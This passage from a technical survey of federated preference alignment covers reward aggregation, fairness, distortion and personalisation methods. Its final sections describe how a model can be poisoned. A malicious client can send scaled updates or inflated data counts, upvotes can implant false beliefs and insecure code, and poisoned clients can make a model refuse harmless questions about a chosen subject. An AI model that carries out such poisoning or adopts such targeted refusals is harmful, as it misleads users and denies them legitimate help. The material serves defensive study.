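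- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if one ranking matches the majority's choice on every pair, the rule should produce that ranking.

The near-copy of B already breaks the second standard. A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, yet B wins.

Ge and colleagues proved that training with the Bradley-Terry loss can break both standards when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Their proof uses answers with two features, $x$ and $y$. The larger group scores an answer at $x + y$ and the smaller group at $-x$. Three of the answers have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The two groups rank these three in opposite orders, so the best fit spaces their rewards evenly, which is possible only if the reward depends on $x$ alone.

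We now add a near-copy of each answer, including one at (−0.01, 0.02) that both groups score 0.01 higher than the answer at (0, 0). The near-copies hardly affect the fit, so the learned reward still depends almost entirely on $x$ and ranks this copy below the answer at (0, 0), even though everybody prefers the copy.

Hollender and Kraiczy explain that pairs of very different answers affect the loss most, while pairs of similar answers affect it little. Disagreement also keeps the feature weights small, because a large weight makes the model confidently wrong about one side's choices. Training therefore does little to put nearly identical answers in the right order.

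Hollender and Kraiczy found similar failures in more flexible models, both polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width. Better data helped more than flexibility did. Under some further assumptions, weighted sums satisfied Pareto optimality when the comparisons covered all directions in feature space evenly and the two answers in each comparison always differed by the same amount, though majority consistency could still fail.

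These are constructed cases, so they don't show how often real reward models overrule a unanimous choice. Thousands of raters will rarely be unanimous, so the problem matters more when a few groups or written principles supply the preferences. Ge and colleagues also designed a voting rule that meets both standards, but it computes a ranking directly instead of minimising a loss, so it is harder to use in ordinary training.

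Majority consistency is also a debatable aim for anyone who wants to protect minorities. In the fasting example, it requires ranking A first, even though the 10% group scores A at 0.

### How far the average can fall

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied how well preference training serves people on average. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best possible average satisfaction to the average satisfaction the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that the method can leave people with half the average satisfaction that was possible.

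In their model, a person who scores two answers at $u$ and $v$ chooses the first with probability $\sigma(s(u - v))$. The larger $s$ is, the more reliably people choose the answer they score higher. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

More data does not lower this limit, which is 1.08 when $s$ is 1, 2.5 when $s$ is 5, and 5 when $s$ is 10.

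The proof uses a population whose comparisons don't reveal which answer has the highest average score. Let $s$ be 10, and suppose 31.6% of people score one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everybody else scores the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses the special answer, while the majority rejects it 73% of the time. These choices balance, so every answer wins half of its comparisons. The special answer has an average score of 0.316 and the others 0.068, but no method can identify the special answer from the comparisons.

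Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) comes as close to the best average as this limit allows. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. Standard RLHF can have about twice as much distortion when $s$ is large, even if the policy can move any distance from the starting model.

When the policy has to stay close to the starting model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $s$. Suppose people mostly compared A and B with a popular third answer, C, which the policy can hardly ever give. The reward model then ranks A and B mainly by how often each was preferred to C. The policy has to choose between A and B, and may pick the one with a far lower average score. Clients with old comparisons of another model's answers could have this problem. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the compared answers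 come from the starting model itself.

Low distortion doesn't protect minorities, because it concerns only the average. In the fasting example, A wins about 60% of its comparisons against each alternative, so NLHF would also give everybody A.

### Testing adaptive weights

In their December 2025 evaluation of federated RLHF, Srewa and colleagues compared four rules for combining the scores from the clients' PluralLLM predictors: the average, the minimum, the maximum and an adaptive rule of their own. Each client represented one country in the Pew surveys. The policy, Gemma 2B, predicted what share of people would choose each option.

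The adaptive rule keeps a history $h_g$ of how well the policy has served each group $g$, and gives the group the weight

$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_k e^{(1-h_k)/0.1}}$$

The weights add up to one. If one group's history is 0.1 lower than another's, its weight is 2.7 times as large. The server then combines the groups' current scores into

$$\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\right)$$

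If a fairness index shows that the groups' scores are already similar, at 0.9 or above, the server uses the plain average instead.

This formula looks like the log-sum-exp rule, but it has no $1/\alpha$ in front, and its weights are positive. For small $z$, $e^z$ is about $1 + z$ and $\log(1 + z)$ is about $z$, so the combined reward is roughly

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_g \alpha_g r_g$$

This is a weighted average divided by $N$. The division doesn't matter, because the system rescales the rewards before each training step. If the three groups in the fasting example have histories of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, their weights are 19%, 31% and 51%. The weighted averages for A, B and C are then 0.22, 0.47 and 0.76. The full formula, multiplied by three, gives 0.23, 0.47 and 0.82.

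The changing weights, not the logarithm, therefore provide the extra help for badly served groups. Each group's weight equals the influence it would have if the server applied the log-sum-exp rule to the histories with an alpha of −10. The adaptive rule's goal is, in effect, a softer version of MaxMin-RLHF's.

Srewa and colleagues conclude that adaptive weighting is consistently the fairest rule, but in some of their results it only ties with the plain average. In one set of runs, the reward was based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one set of shares into another. The two rules had the same fairness index on Wasserstein distance (0.99), Kullback-Leibler divergence (0.94) and agreement in ranking (0.91). They also tied on these measures when the reward was cosine similarity.

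The switch to the plain average probably explains the ties. Before reinforcement learning began, the fairness index was 0.98 for Wasserstein distance and 0.97 for cosine similarity. Both are above the 0.9 threshold, so the adaptive weights may never have been used. The index can also make groups look more equally served than they are.

The rules differed more when the policy had to rank the options. With a reward for putting options in the right positions, adaptive weighting raised the average score from 0.58 to 0.61, but the worst-served country scored 0.45, compared with 0.47 under the plain average. The paper's discussion gives 0.61 as the worst-served country's score, but its results table lists that figure as the average score.

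Another problem is that the paper defines the Wasserstein and Kullback-Leibler rewards as distances, for which 0 is a perfect match. Because reinforcement learning maximises reward, these definitions, taken literally, would train the policy away from people's opinions. The minimum rule would select the best-served country, and the adaptive rule would favour countries that were already well served.

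In the runs with the Wasserstein reward, the average distance fell from 0.10 to 0.05, so the code presumably reversed the sign somewhere, though the formulas don't show where. If the reversal came after the server combined the scores, the labels on the minimum and maximum results for those rewards are swapped.

In *APPA*, Srewa and colleagues defined every reward so that higher is better and raised the threshold for switching to the plain average to 0.99. They tested three models on the same surveys. For predicting shares, the table lists the average score across countries, followed by the worst-served country's score.

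| Rule | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Llama, 3 billion | Qwen, 0.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.839, 0.812 | 0.826, 0.802 | 0.726, 0.706 |
| Minimum | 0.834, 0.808 | 0.826, 0.801 | 0.810, 0.786 |
| Adaptive | 0.861, 0.843 | 0.848, 0.834 | 0.824, 0.809 |

The adaptive rule did best on both measures for all three models. Its largest gain for a worst-served group came when Gemma ranked options. That group's score was 0.461, compared with 0.359 under the plain average. The adaptive rule did not always do best on a second survey, which covered groups within the United States, because with Qwen the minimum rule had a higher average score (0.823 against 0.780).

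These results favour adaptive weighting, but differences in which countries each rule prioritises cannot fully explain them. If training worked equally well under every rule, training on the plain average should produce the highest average score, but it didn't for any model in the table. Training on the minimum should help the worst-served country most, yet for Gemma and Llama that country scored slightly lower than it did with the plain average. The adaptive rule may have made training itself more effective. Training on the plain average slightly lowered Qwen's score, from 0.730 to 0.726.

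Predicting shares also involved little conflict. In the table, the worst-served country is never more than 0.03 below the average, whereas the gap reached 0.11 when the policies ranked options. A policy that predicts shares can choose numbers between two countries' opinions, but an assistant advising a patient often can't compromise in this way.

### Keeping more than one answer

Developers can wait until after training to choose a rule. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe training a small portfolio of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for every rule in a wide range. People can then compare how the policies behave instead of debating values of alpha.

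They also describe training a set of reward functions that disagree in the same proportions as people do. In the fasting example, 60% of the functions would score A higher than C, and 40% would score C higher. The assistant could use them to show a patient both answers. This approach needs no group labels, but people still have to decide what the assistant should do when it can give only one answer.

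Much of the conflict disappears if different people can receive different answers. In the fasting example, giving each group its favourite answer produces an average score of 0.99, compared with 0.63 when everybody gets A. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends NLHF so that a single policy can adapt its answers to the groups a user belongs to, even when the groups overlap. With enough data, the limit on distortion then applies within every group as well as across the whole population.

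They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary NLHF. The method requires data on which groups each user belongs to, and smaller groups require more participants overall. To get the same guarantee, a group that makes up 10% of the population needs six times as many people in the whole study as a group that makes up 60%.

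## Training one model for everyone or one for each client

Clients need an aggregation rule only if they share a model. Sharing helps because one doctor rarely makes enough comparisons to train a good reward model, and much of what the model has to learn, such as how to tell a clear explanation from a muddled one, is the same for everybody. However, giving each group in the fasting example its own favourite answer removed most of the conflict. Personalisation methods therefore try to share the common part and keep the rest separate.

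### Why a single policy stops improving

Federated DPO, as Ye and colleagues built it, ends with one policy for all the clients. Jiang proved a limit on how well this kind of training works. The quantity in question is the squared length of the average loss's gradient, averaged over all rounds. At zero, no small change to the policy would lower the average loss. Jiang's bound on it is

$$\frac{2(\mathcal{L}_0-\mathcal{L}^*)}{\eta E R}+\frac{8L\eta\zeta^2}{S}+16L^2\eta^2E\kappa^2+\frac{16L^2\eta^2E^2\zeta^2}{S}$$

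where $\eta$ is the step size, $E$ the number of training steps a client takes per round, $R$ the number of rounds, $S$ the number of clients per round, and $L$ a measure of how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. In words, the terms are:

- the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible one, divided by the amount of training, which shrinks with every extra round;
- the noise $\zeta^2$ from training on small batches, which averages out as more clients join each round;
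- the differences $\kappa^2$ between the clients' gradients, which neither extra rounds nor extra clients reduce;
- batch noise again, this time building up over the steps a client takes between uploads.

The gradient differences persist even at the best reward gap, which is 0.85 for the earlier population that splits 70 to 30 between answers A and B. There, the majority's upward pushes of 0.3 and the minority's downward pushes of 0.7 cancel on average, but $\kappa^2$ is still 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. In every round, the two groups of clients take several steps in opposite directions before the server averages their results, and that average is not quite the point where the shared loss is lowest.

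Halving the step size cuts the gradient-difference term to a quarter but doubles the number of rounds needed to close the starting gap. If the step size shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{R}$, all four terms approach zero as training gets longer, so the gradient differences set a floor only when the step size is fixed. Jiang also states a lower bound of order $E\kappa^2/S$ for some problems, whatever the algorithm. This is hard to reconcile with the upper bound, because $E\kappa^2/S$ doesn't shrink with more rounds or smaller steps.

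A smaller step size does not solve the bigger problem, which is that minimizing the average loss leaves some clients with a high loss. At a gap of 0.85, the loss is 0.36 for clients who prefer A and 1.20 for clients who prefer B. A reward model that had learned nothing and scored both answers equally would have a loss of 0.69, which is better for the minority who prefer B. Separate models could bring both losses close to zero.

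Jiang's experiments barely test the gradient-difference term. Five clients, each with 120 comparisons, trained DistilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million parameters, at a step size of 0.0001. The term contains the square of the step size, so it was tiny. The final gap fell from 0.87 with one local step per round to 0.10 with three and 0.04 with six, even though more local steps should make clients drift further apart. The number of clients per round had the effect the theory predicts. The proof assumes a simpler policy than a real language model, one that computes its probabilities from a weighted sum of fixed features.

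In *FedPDPO*, Zhu, Yi and colleagues (2026) saw more obvious harm when they trained federated DPO with 11 clients on comparisons about vulnerabilities in computer code. When all the clients had similar data, average accuracy was 87.18% and the worst-served client scored 78%. When their data differed, the average was 80.27% and the worst-served client scored 60%. But whether code is vulnerable presumably has a right answer, so these clients probably had different problems rather than different values.

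### Private parts of a shared model

An alternative to a single model is to train a separate one for each preference group, as FedBiscuit does with its selectors. If clients are grouped correctly, the conflict within each model disappears. But each model learns from fewer clients, and somebody who shares one group's taste for short answers and another's views on religion has to choose between the two groups.

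Another option is to split the model itself into a shared part and a private part. In pFedDPO, the method that *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* introduces, each client keeps a small LoRA adapter that never leaves it. A round works as follows:

1. The server sends out the shared base model.
2. Each client attaches its own adapter and trains the base and the adapter together for a few steps.
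3. The client uploads the change to the base and stores the adapter until the next round.
4. The server averages the changes.

The adapter is meant to learn what is peculiar to the client, so that the updates to the base conflict less. In Jiang's bound, $\kappa^2$ becomes the difference that remains after each client's adapter has accounted for as much as it can. The bound also gains an extra term, because an adapter that trains for only three steps a round never fully converges. The remaining difference is guaranteed to be smaller only under further conditions, chiefly that the clients' adapters change the model in similar directions. An adapter attached to the attention layers also can't account for disagreements that affect other layers.

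The experiments used the same small model and the same numbers of clients and comparisons as Jiang's. On Reddit comments, pFedDPO ended with a gradient about a tenth as long as federated DPO's (0.02 against 0.2), but it predicted people's choices correctly about 80% of the time, against 82% for federated DPO. On HH-RLHF it did better, at about 95% against 92%. These accuracies are for comparisons the models had trained on. The researchers had also divided the comparisons among the clients at random, which left little for an adapter to personalise. The tests therefore show that private adapters do no great harm, but not how much they help when people disagree.

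FedPDPO makes the opposite split. The LoRA adapter is shared, the original language model stays frozen, and each client has a private *head*, the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into probabilities for the next word. Each client also has a private reward head that gives an answer a score directly, and a small private layer that feeds both heads. Training uses the DPO loss, but adds the reward head's score gap to the gap implied by the policy's probabilities:

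$$\Delta = \Delta_{\text{policy}} + w\,s\,\Delta_{\text{reward head}}$$

The factor $s$ puts the two gaps on the same scale, and $w$ changes steadily over the rounds to give the reward head more influence. Each client first trains its private components with the adapter frozen, then trains the adapter with the private components frozen. Zhu and colleagues report gains of up to 4.80% in average accuracy. The reward head can rank answers but doesn't write them, so the text may not improve as much as the ranking.

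The two designs differ in how much data each client uploads. A client that sends changes to a whole 7-billion-parameter model uploads about 14 gigabytes per round, compared with 8 megabytes for a small adapter. In both designs, the private part stays private only if the client runs the whole model itself. A hospital could do that, but a phone that relies on a company's server would have to send its private part to that server.

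### A list of numbers for each user

The policy can also stay the same for everyone and take a description of the user as an extra input. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) built such a system, FedVPA-GP, in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*. It summarises each client's preferences in a *latent variable*, a list of 32 unobserved numbers that a small network estimates from the client's comparisons. The network uses the difference between the model's representations of the chosen and rejected answers.

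Estimates from a few comparisons are unreliable, so methods of this kind pull every client's numbers towards a common default. When there is very little data, the pull outweighs it and all clients end up with nearly the same numbers, a problem researchers call posterior collapse. FedVPA-GP counters this by replacing the common default with a mixture of other clients' estimates, and each client learns which of the others to weight most heavily. The server also sorts the clients into clusters, and training draws each client's numbers towards a reference point for its cluster while keeping the reference points far apart.

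Koo and colleagues gave half the clients only helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF and the other half only harmlessness comparisons. After the clients had trained a selector together, the server used it to train a policy that takes a client's numbers as input. GPT-4o then compared the policy's answers with those of an untrained baseline. The table shows how often the trained policy, Gemma-2B, won. "Plain latent variable" is the same approach without the two remedies for collapse.

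| Method | Helpfulness, 10 clients | Harmlessness, 10 clients | Helpfulness, 100 clients | Harmlessness, 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated DPO | 52.34% | 83.12% | 41.22% | 75.33% |
| FedBiscuit | 51.65% | 82.45% | 43.44% | 76.05% |
| Plain latent variable | 66.82% | 89.15% | 53.25% | 80.42% |
| FedVPA-GP | 73.21% | 96.34% | 60.15% | 92.45% |

The pattern was the same with Qwen-2, a model with half a billion parameters, though the scores were lower. FedVPA-GP still outperformed FedBiscuit when 80% of the clients were in one group and 20% in the other.

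The published formula makes these results puzzling. The selector's scores for the letters "A" and "B" are

$$\text{scores}(A,B \mid z) = \text{base scores}(A,B) + f(z)$$

where $z$ is the client's list of numbers. The adjustment $f(z)$ does not depend on the answers. For a client with a fixed $z$, it adds the same amount to "A" for every pair, so it can favour whichever answer comes first, but it cannot turn a preference for helpful answers into one for harmless answers. Unless the code differs from the formula, it is unclear how this selector could teach the policy to treat the two groups differently.

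The list and its margins of error take up only 256 bytes, but they reveal a good deal about what a client likes, as the losses do in FedBiscuit. The server uses them to form clusters and forwards them to the clients in the next round.

### One starting point that each client tunes

All these designs try to avoid training the same parameters on opposing preferences. Kim and colleagues found in August 2026 that training shared parameters on them can be useful, provided each client then tunes the result on its own data.

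Their 40 simulated clients were the ones with opposed tastes in difficulty and humour. GPT-4o-mini wrote two answers to each of 52,000 prompts. Half the pairs had a simple answer and a PhD-level one, and the other half had a humorous answer and a serious one. Over 200 rounds, the clients trained LoRA adapters for a reward model with half a billion parameters, with five clients per round taking 30 training steps each. Then every client trained its own copy for ten more steps, on at most 160 comparisons. The table gives the accuracy on comparisons the clients held back.

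| Starting point | Equal groups, before tuning | After ten steps | Groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5, before tuning | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 50.45% | 52.15% | 59.85% | 60.50% |
| A separate model for each true group | 92.20% | 91.45% | 92.10% | 91.50% |
| FedAvg | 50.40% | 93.45% | 61.80% | 61.75% |
| FedAvg, sampling groups equally | – | – | 54.95% | 92.35% |

With equal groups, the FedAvg model did no better than chance, but after ten steps it outperformed models trained separately for each client's true group.

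Kim and colleagues explain this by dividing what a client learns into two parts. A client that likes simple answers and one that likes PhD-level answers both have to learn to recognise how difficult an answer is, and they differ only in which kind they prefer. When the server averages their models, the changes that help to recognise difficulty add up, and the changes that favour one kind of answer cancel. The averaged model therefore detects difficulty well but barely favours either kind. A few local training steps are then enough to teach it a client's preference.

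The reward gaps fit this account. Before tuning, the FedAvg model's average gap was +2.38 on comparisons it got right and −2.34 on those it got wrong, so a small change could reverse a wrong answer. Ten tuning steps corrected 92% of the wrong answers and kept 94% of the right ones. The pooled model was just as inaccurate but far more confident, with average gaps of +16.00 and −15.77, and ten steps corrected only 21% of its mistakes. After one step, a client's gradient also changed about a tenth as much for the FedAvg model as for the pooled one, so successive steps kept moving the model in the same direction.

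The pooled model's confidence suggests that it had trained for too long. When people split evenly between two answers, a reward gap of zero gives the lowest average loss, 0.69. Gaps of about 16 in both directions give an average loss of about 8. The numbers of prompts and clients imply that each pair of answers went to only one client, so the model could memorise the choices without being trained on conflicting choices for the same pair. The separate models were overconfident too, with an average gap of −12.39 on their mistakes. Better-calibrated pooled and separate models might have adapted faster. Kim and colleagues also did not compare FedAvg with pooled methods that tell the model whose choice it is predicting. With a learning rate one tenth as large, most of FedAvg's advantage over pooled training disappeared.

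FedAvg's advantage also grew when clients took more steps between uploads. In Jiang's bound, however, conflicts between clients do more harm when local training is long and steps are large. The two results are compatible because Jiang evaluates the shared policy as the final product, while Kim and colleagues use the shared model only as a starting point.

### When the groups are unequal

With groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5, the opposing changes no longer cancel. Thirty clients wanted simple answers and ten wanted PhD-level ones, so the shared model leaned heavily towards simple answers. The average gap on its mistakes was −27.02, compared with −2.34 for equal groups. Local training moved nearly all of those gaps in the right direction, but ten steps were far too few and corrected only 2% of the mistakes.

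Group size does not explain everything, though. Twenty clients liked humour and twenty didn't, so their preferences on humour should have cancelled out. Yet before tuning, the model was right about 98% of the time for the group that wanted simple and humorous answers, and only about 10% of the time for the group that wanted the opposite on both counts. It had evidently come to favour humour as well. Each round included five clients, so chance differences in who took part may have been enough to cause this.

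Sampling the groups equally fixed both problems. In each round the server picked one client from every group and a fifth client at random, which raised accuracy after ten steps from 61.75% to 92.35%. This gives each member of a small group more influence, as weighting groups equally does. But the aim here is to leave every client about equally far from the model that suits it best, rather than to choose a fairer compromise.

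In practice, the groups are unknown, so Kim and colleagues designed FedGD to find them. For the first half of the rounds, the server groups clients much as FedBiscuit does, but lets the groups differ in size. It then keeps the list of groups, discards the models used to find them, and trains one new reward model with equal sampling. When set to find four groups, FedGD recovered the true ones exactly. When set to find only two, it separated clients who prefer simple answers from those who prefer PhD-level ones, and accuracy after ten steps was still 91.00%. An imperfect grouping can be good enough because it affects only which clients take part in each round, not which model a client receives. In FedBiscuit, the grouping does determine which model a client receives, and accuracy after ten steps was 77.85%.

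Like FedBiscuit, FedGD needs to know each client's group and to reach every client repeatedly, so it suits hospitals better than phones.

Training for longer removes most of the problem without any grouping. When Kim and colleagues trained FedAvg for 400 rounds instead of 200, its accuracy after ten local steps rose from 61.75% to 90.55%. FedGD, which used the same 400 rounds to find the groups and train the model, reached 92.35%. After 80 local steps, FedAvg reached 93.80% and FedGD 93.75%. Equal sampling therefore saves time, which matters on weak devices, but it didn't produce a better model in the end.

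### Thirty-four real annotators

The results were much less dramatic with real people. Kim and colleagues used 144,502 comparisons of Reddit post summaries made by 34 annotators. After 240 local steps, FedGD predicted the annotators' choices correctly 64.41% of the time, FedAvg 63.00% and pooled training 61.00%. Models trained on only one annotator's data reached 54.59%.

FedGD's lead over FedAvg is too small to rely on. With only 1,700 test comparisons, 50 per annotator, chance can move either score by more than a point, and the results come from a single run. FedGD's scores had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across annotators, which is about what chance would produce with 50 comparisons each even if the model served everyone equally well. FedAvg's standard deviation was 9.1 points, more than chance would usually produce, so FedGD may have served people more evenly.

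A larger model helped more than a better method did. With Gemma-2B, FedAvg reached 71.47% and FedGD 72.35%. FedAvg had already scored 71.29% before any local tuning, so personalisation added only 0.18 points. Kim and colleagues describe the annotators' preferences as genuinely varied, but the small gains may mean that the annotators disagreed far less than the simulated clients, or that tuning failed to pick up their differences. Patients with different religions probably disagree more than people rating summaries of Reddit posts, but probably don't divide as neatly as the simulated groups.

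### Clients with almost no data

Local tuning requires each client to have comparisons to tune on. The simulated clients had about 1,200 each and the Reddit annotators about 4,000 on average, which is more than most phone users will ever make.

*Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (Yang, Yuan and Yang, 2026) aims to adapt a language model to each client using 20 of that client's examples. Its method, APO, trains a small add-on that adjusts the model's answers. Each client states how much weight it gives to goals such as helpfulness and safety. The server groups clients whose weights and current losses call for similar corrections, and trains one starting version of the add-on per group. Clients then practice the tuning by repeatedly adapting this version to a few examples, and the server adjusts it so that the next adaptation works better.

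The tests used two language models with 3 billion parameters, and a separate reward model scored the answers according to each client's weights. For Llama on one dataset, the average score was 0.72 without training, 0.76 with FedAvg and 0.83 with APO. For Qwen on another, the scores were 0.37, 0.61 and 0.67. All the trained versions had 20 examples for local tuning.

APO's gain over its FedAvg baseline may not come from giving groups separate starting points, because the two methods also differ in rehearsal. The result therefore may not contradict Kim and colleagues, who got the best results from a single starting point. APO's clients also disagree only about how to trade one goal against another. None of them considers harmful what another considers helpful, which is a harder conflict to learn from 20 examples.

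FedVPA-GP needs no local training for a new client. It only has to estimate the client's list of numbers, which still requires some comparisons from that client. In a test with ten clients who had not taken part in training, its helpfulness score was 63.16%, close to the 65.28% for clients who had. The plain version's score fell from 56.23% for participating clients to 49.25% for new ones. In *FaST*, Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues study the problem of having only a small set of annotations per user, and built two datasets for this purpose.

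A client with no comparisons gets the shared model untuned, and a model that adapts well can perform poorly before tuning. With equal groups, the FedAvg model that adapted so well was right only half the time before tuning. With unequal groups, FedGD's model scored 54.95% before tuning, while the FedAvg model from the 200-round run scored 61.80% because it suited the majority. A developer who expects many people never to give feedback may therefore need a second model for them, and would still have to choose an aggregation rule for it.

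### Conflicts that personalisation cannot settle

Some decisions apply to everybody. A hospital's assistant can explain fasting differently to different patients, but the hospital needs one rule for when the assistant must tell somebody to call an ambulance. If doctors disagree about that rule, the hospital has to choose it using one of the compromises between groups.

Other answers affect people who never made a comparison. A parent who asks about vaccines may prefer to hear that vaccination can wait, but the child and the child's classmates bear part of the risk. An assistant trained only on that parent's choices would get better at pleasing the parent without accounting for anyone else. Averaging over many clients would include other parents' preferences, but not the children's.

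Personalising by client can also miss differences between the people within each client. If the client is a hospital, its private adapter reflects what most of its doctors prefer. Doctors in the minority are still outvoted, and patients get an assistant that suits the staff. Giving each patient a separate adapter would solve this, but a patient provides far fewer comparisons to train on than a hospital does.

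Even where each person can have a separate model, it may not be good for them. Someone who keeps choosing answers that agree with them will train an assistant to agree more and more, until all the answers they choose between agree with them. Koo and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation could create "filter bubbles" that reinforce harmful biases. The experiments here could not detect this, because most measured how well a model predicts a person's own choices, and a model that has learned that person's prejudices scores well on that. Dong, Hu and colleagues, in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, propose measuring fairness and unintended effects alongside accuracy.

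Private adapters make such effects harder to notice. The ethics statement for pFedDPO notes that an adapter could encode harmful preferences that averaging would have moderated, and recommends monitoring or regular audits. But by design, the server never receives the adapter. A client could test its own model on a fixed set of safety questions and report only the result, but a dishonest client could report a false one.

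## How much a poisoning minority can change

A client can change the model everybody receives by submitting false information during shared training, which researchers call *poisoning*. Falsifying its private adapter would mainly affect its own users. Poisoning is easy to attempt in federated systems because the server never receives the comparisons and so cannot check them.

### Types of poisoning

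An attacker can falsify the data a client trains on or the update it sends. If the data is false, the client trains as instructed, but on records that misstate what people prefer. For example, somebody at a hospital might record that its doctors preferred answers telling patients to avoid a vaccine. A client that accidentally swaps chosen and rejected answers also trains on false records. To falsify the update, the attacker takes over the client's software and sends any numbers they like, including ones that no real training would produce.

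The attacker also needs to control some clients. They can compromise real ones, for instance by breaking into people's phones, or register fake accounts. A compromised client has real data, which makes a convincing update easier to build, but fake accounts are much cheaper.

Attackers also have different aims. A rival company might want general damage, making the assistant slightly worse at everything. Someone else might want to change its answers on one subject and leave the rest alone. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) concentrates on general damage, partly because it affects every user. In preference learning, a change confined to one subject is probably the bigger worry. Someone who wants to influence what patients hear about a vaccine has no reason to make the assistant worse at other subjects.

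### Why one message can outweigh nine

Suppose ten clients have equal weight, and nine honest ones each send an update of +0.10 for some parameter. The tenth wants the average to be −0.50. The ten updates must then add up to −5.0. The honest ones add up to 0.9, so the attacker sends −5.9:

$$\frac{9 \times 0.10 - 5.9}{10} = -0.50$$

The attacker does not need to know exactly what the others will send. If the honest clients actually send 0.12 each, the average is still −0.48. Adding more clients doesn't help, because the attacker can send a larger number. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) leaves plain averaging out of its experiments because a single malicious client can reduce a model trained that way to near guesswork. Under secure aggregation, the server would receive only the total of −5.0, not the attacker's −5.9.

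False comparisons have a much smaller effect in this example. If the tenth client trains normally on them and gets −0.10, the average falls only from 0.10 to 0.08.

A client can also gain influence in FedAvg by overstating how many comparisons it has, because FedAvg weights clients by the counts they report. If nine clients have 1,000 comparisons each and the tenth claims 91,000, the tenth gets 91% of the weight without sending an unusually large update.

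A vote is safer, since it can change the total by only one, but randomised response weakens this protection. Suppose an attacker takes over 1% of phones, all belonging to people who would have voted for A, and makes them always report B. Without added noise, the estimated support for A falls by 1 percentage point. With an epsilon of 1, it falls by about 1.6 points, and with an epsilon of 0.1, by about 10.5. The drop is larger because the server scales up all reports to correct for the noise, including the attacker's, which have no noise added.

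### What one ordinary user's votes can do

An attacker may not need to modify the software. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who could only write prompts and vote the model's answers up or down. The attacker prompted the model to produce both true and false statements about a subject, then upvoted the false ones.

These were simulations on open 7-billion-parameter models trained on pooled feedback, not attacks on a live product. In most runs, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training items. The main experiments used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from separate upvotes and downvotes instead of comparisons. After training, the researchers asked the model to choose between a true statement and a false one.

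Before the attack, the model chose the false statement about an invented animal 5% of the time. Afterward, it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on how the attacker had worded the prompts. The rate for false financial news rose from 34% to about 81%. After the attack, the model also chose insecure code over secure code 53% of the time.

The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 poisoned votes and 10,000 ordinary items, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned votes all shift the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback mostly concerns other things and so doesn't counteract them. If that is right, a large, busy service gets little protection from its size.

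The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. For the invented animal and the false news, the model went back to its original answers, even when 40% of 5,000 items were poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned items out of 10,000, false claims appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of the programs the model wrote after only 200 poisoned items. The researchers attribute this to the model already being able to write the code both ways, so the votes only had to change which way was more likely. Preferences probably resemble the code more than the invented animal, because an assistant can already advise a patient for or against keeping a fast.

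Hillel and colleagues describe the effect under DPO as comparable, but the figures they give are far smaller, at 11% for choices between two statements and 5% for written answers.

Federated clients often have more freedom than this attacker did. A client that stores its own comparisons can write both answers itself instead of having to get the model to produce them. Hillel and colleagues also tested this, as an upper limit on what poisoned feedback could do. When they put false items directly into the training data, again as 10% of 2,000 items, the model chose the false statement 97% of the time and repeated it in 93% of its written answers. Clients don't have this freedom in designs where the server writes both answers and clients only vote.

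### Refusals on a chosen subject

The closest federated evidence comes from *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025), which tests an attack that teaches a model to refuse harmless questions about one subject. In each of 30 rounds, ten clients trained LoRA adapters for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and the server combined them with FedAvg. Honest clients had 500 ordinary examples each, including a few that taught the model to refuse dangerous requests. Malicious clients had 500 examples built around refusals on the target subject. In a second version of the attack, the malicious clients also changed their training procedure to strengthen the effect.

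The researchers varied the share of malicious clients from 1% to 20%, and the model refused more questions as the share rose. With 10% malicious clients, it refused 58.75% of questions on the target subject when the attacker used only false data, and 66.25% when the attacker also manipulated the training. It refused fewer than 10% of questions on other subjects.

Those figures are averages over four targets: the Democratic Party, men, gamers and lawyers. Al Mamun and colleagues report the Democratic Party separately for the case where two clients in ten are malicious. Helpfulness is scored from 1 to 5. A higher safety score means the model refuses more of the requests it should refuse.

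| Attack | Refusals about the Democratic Party | Refusals on other subjects | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.23 | 95 |
| False data | 95% | 13% | 4.20 | 92.5 |
| Manipulated training | 98% | 2% | 4.18 | 90 |

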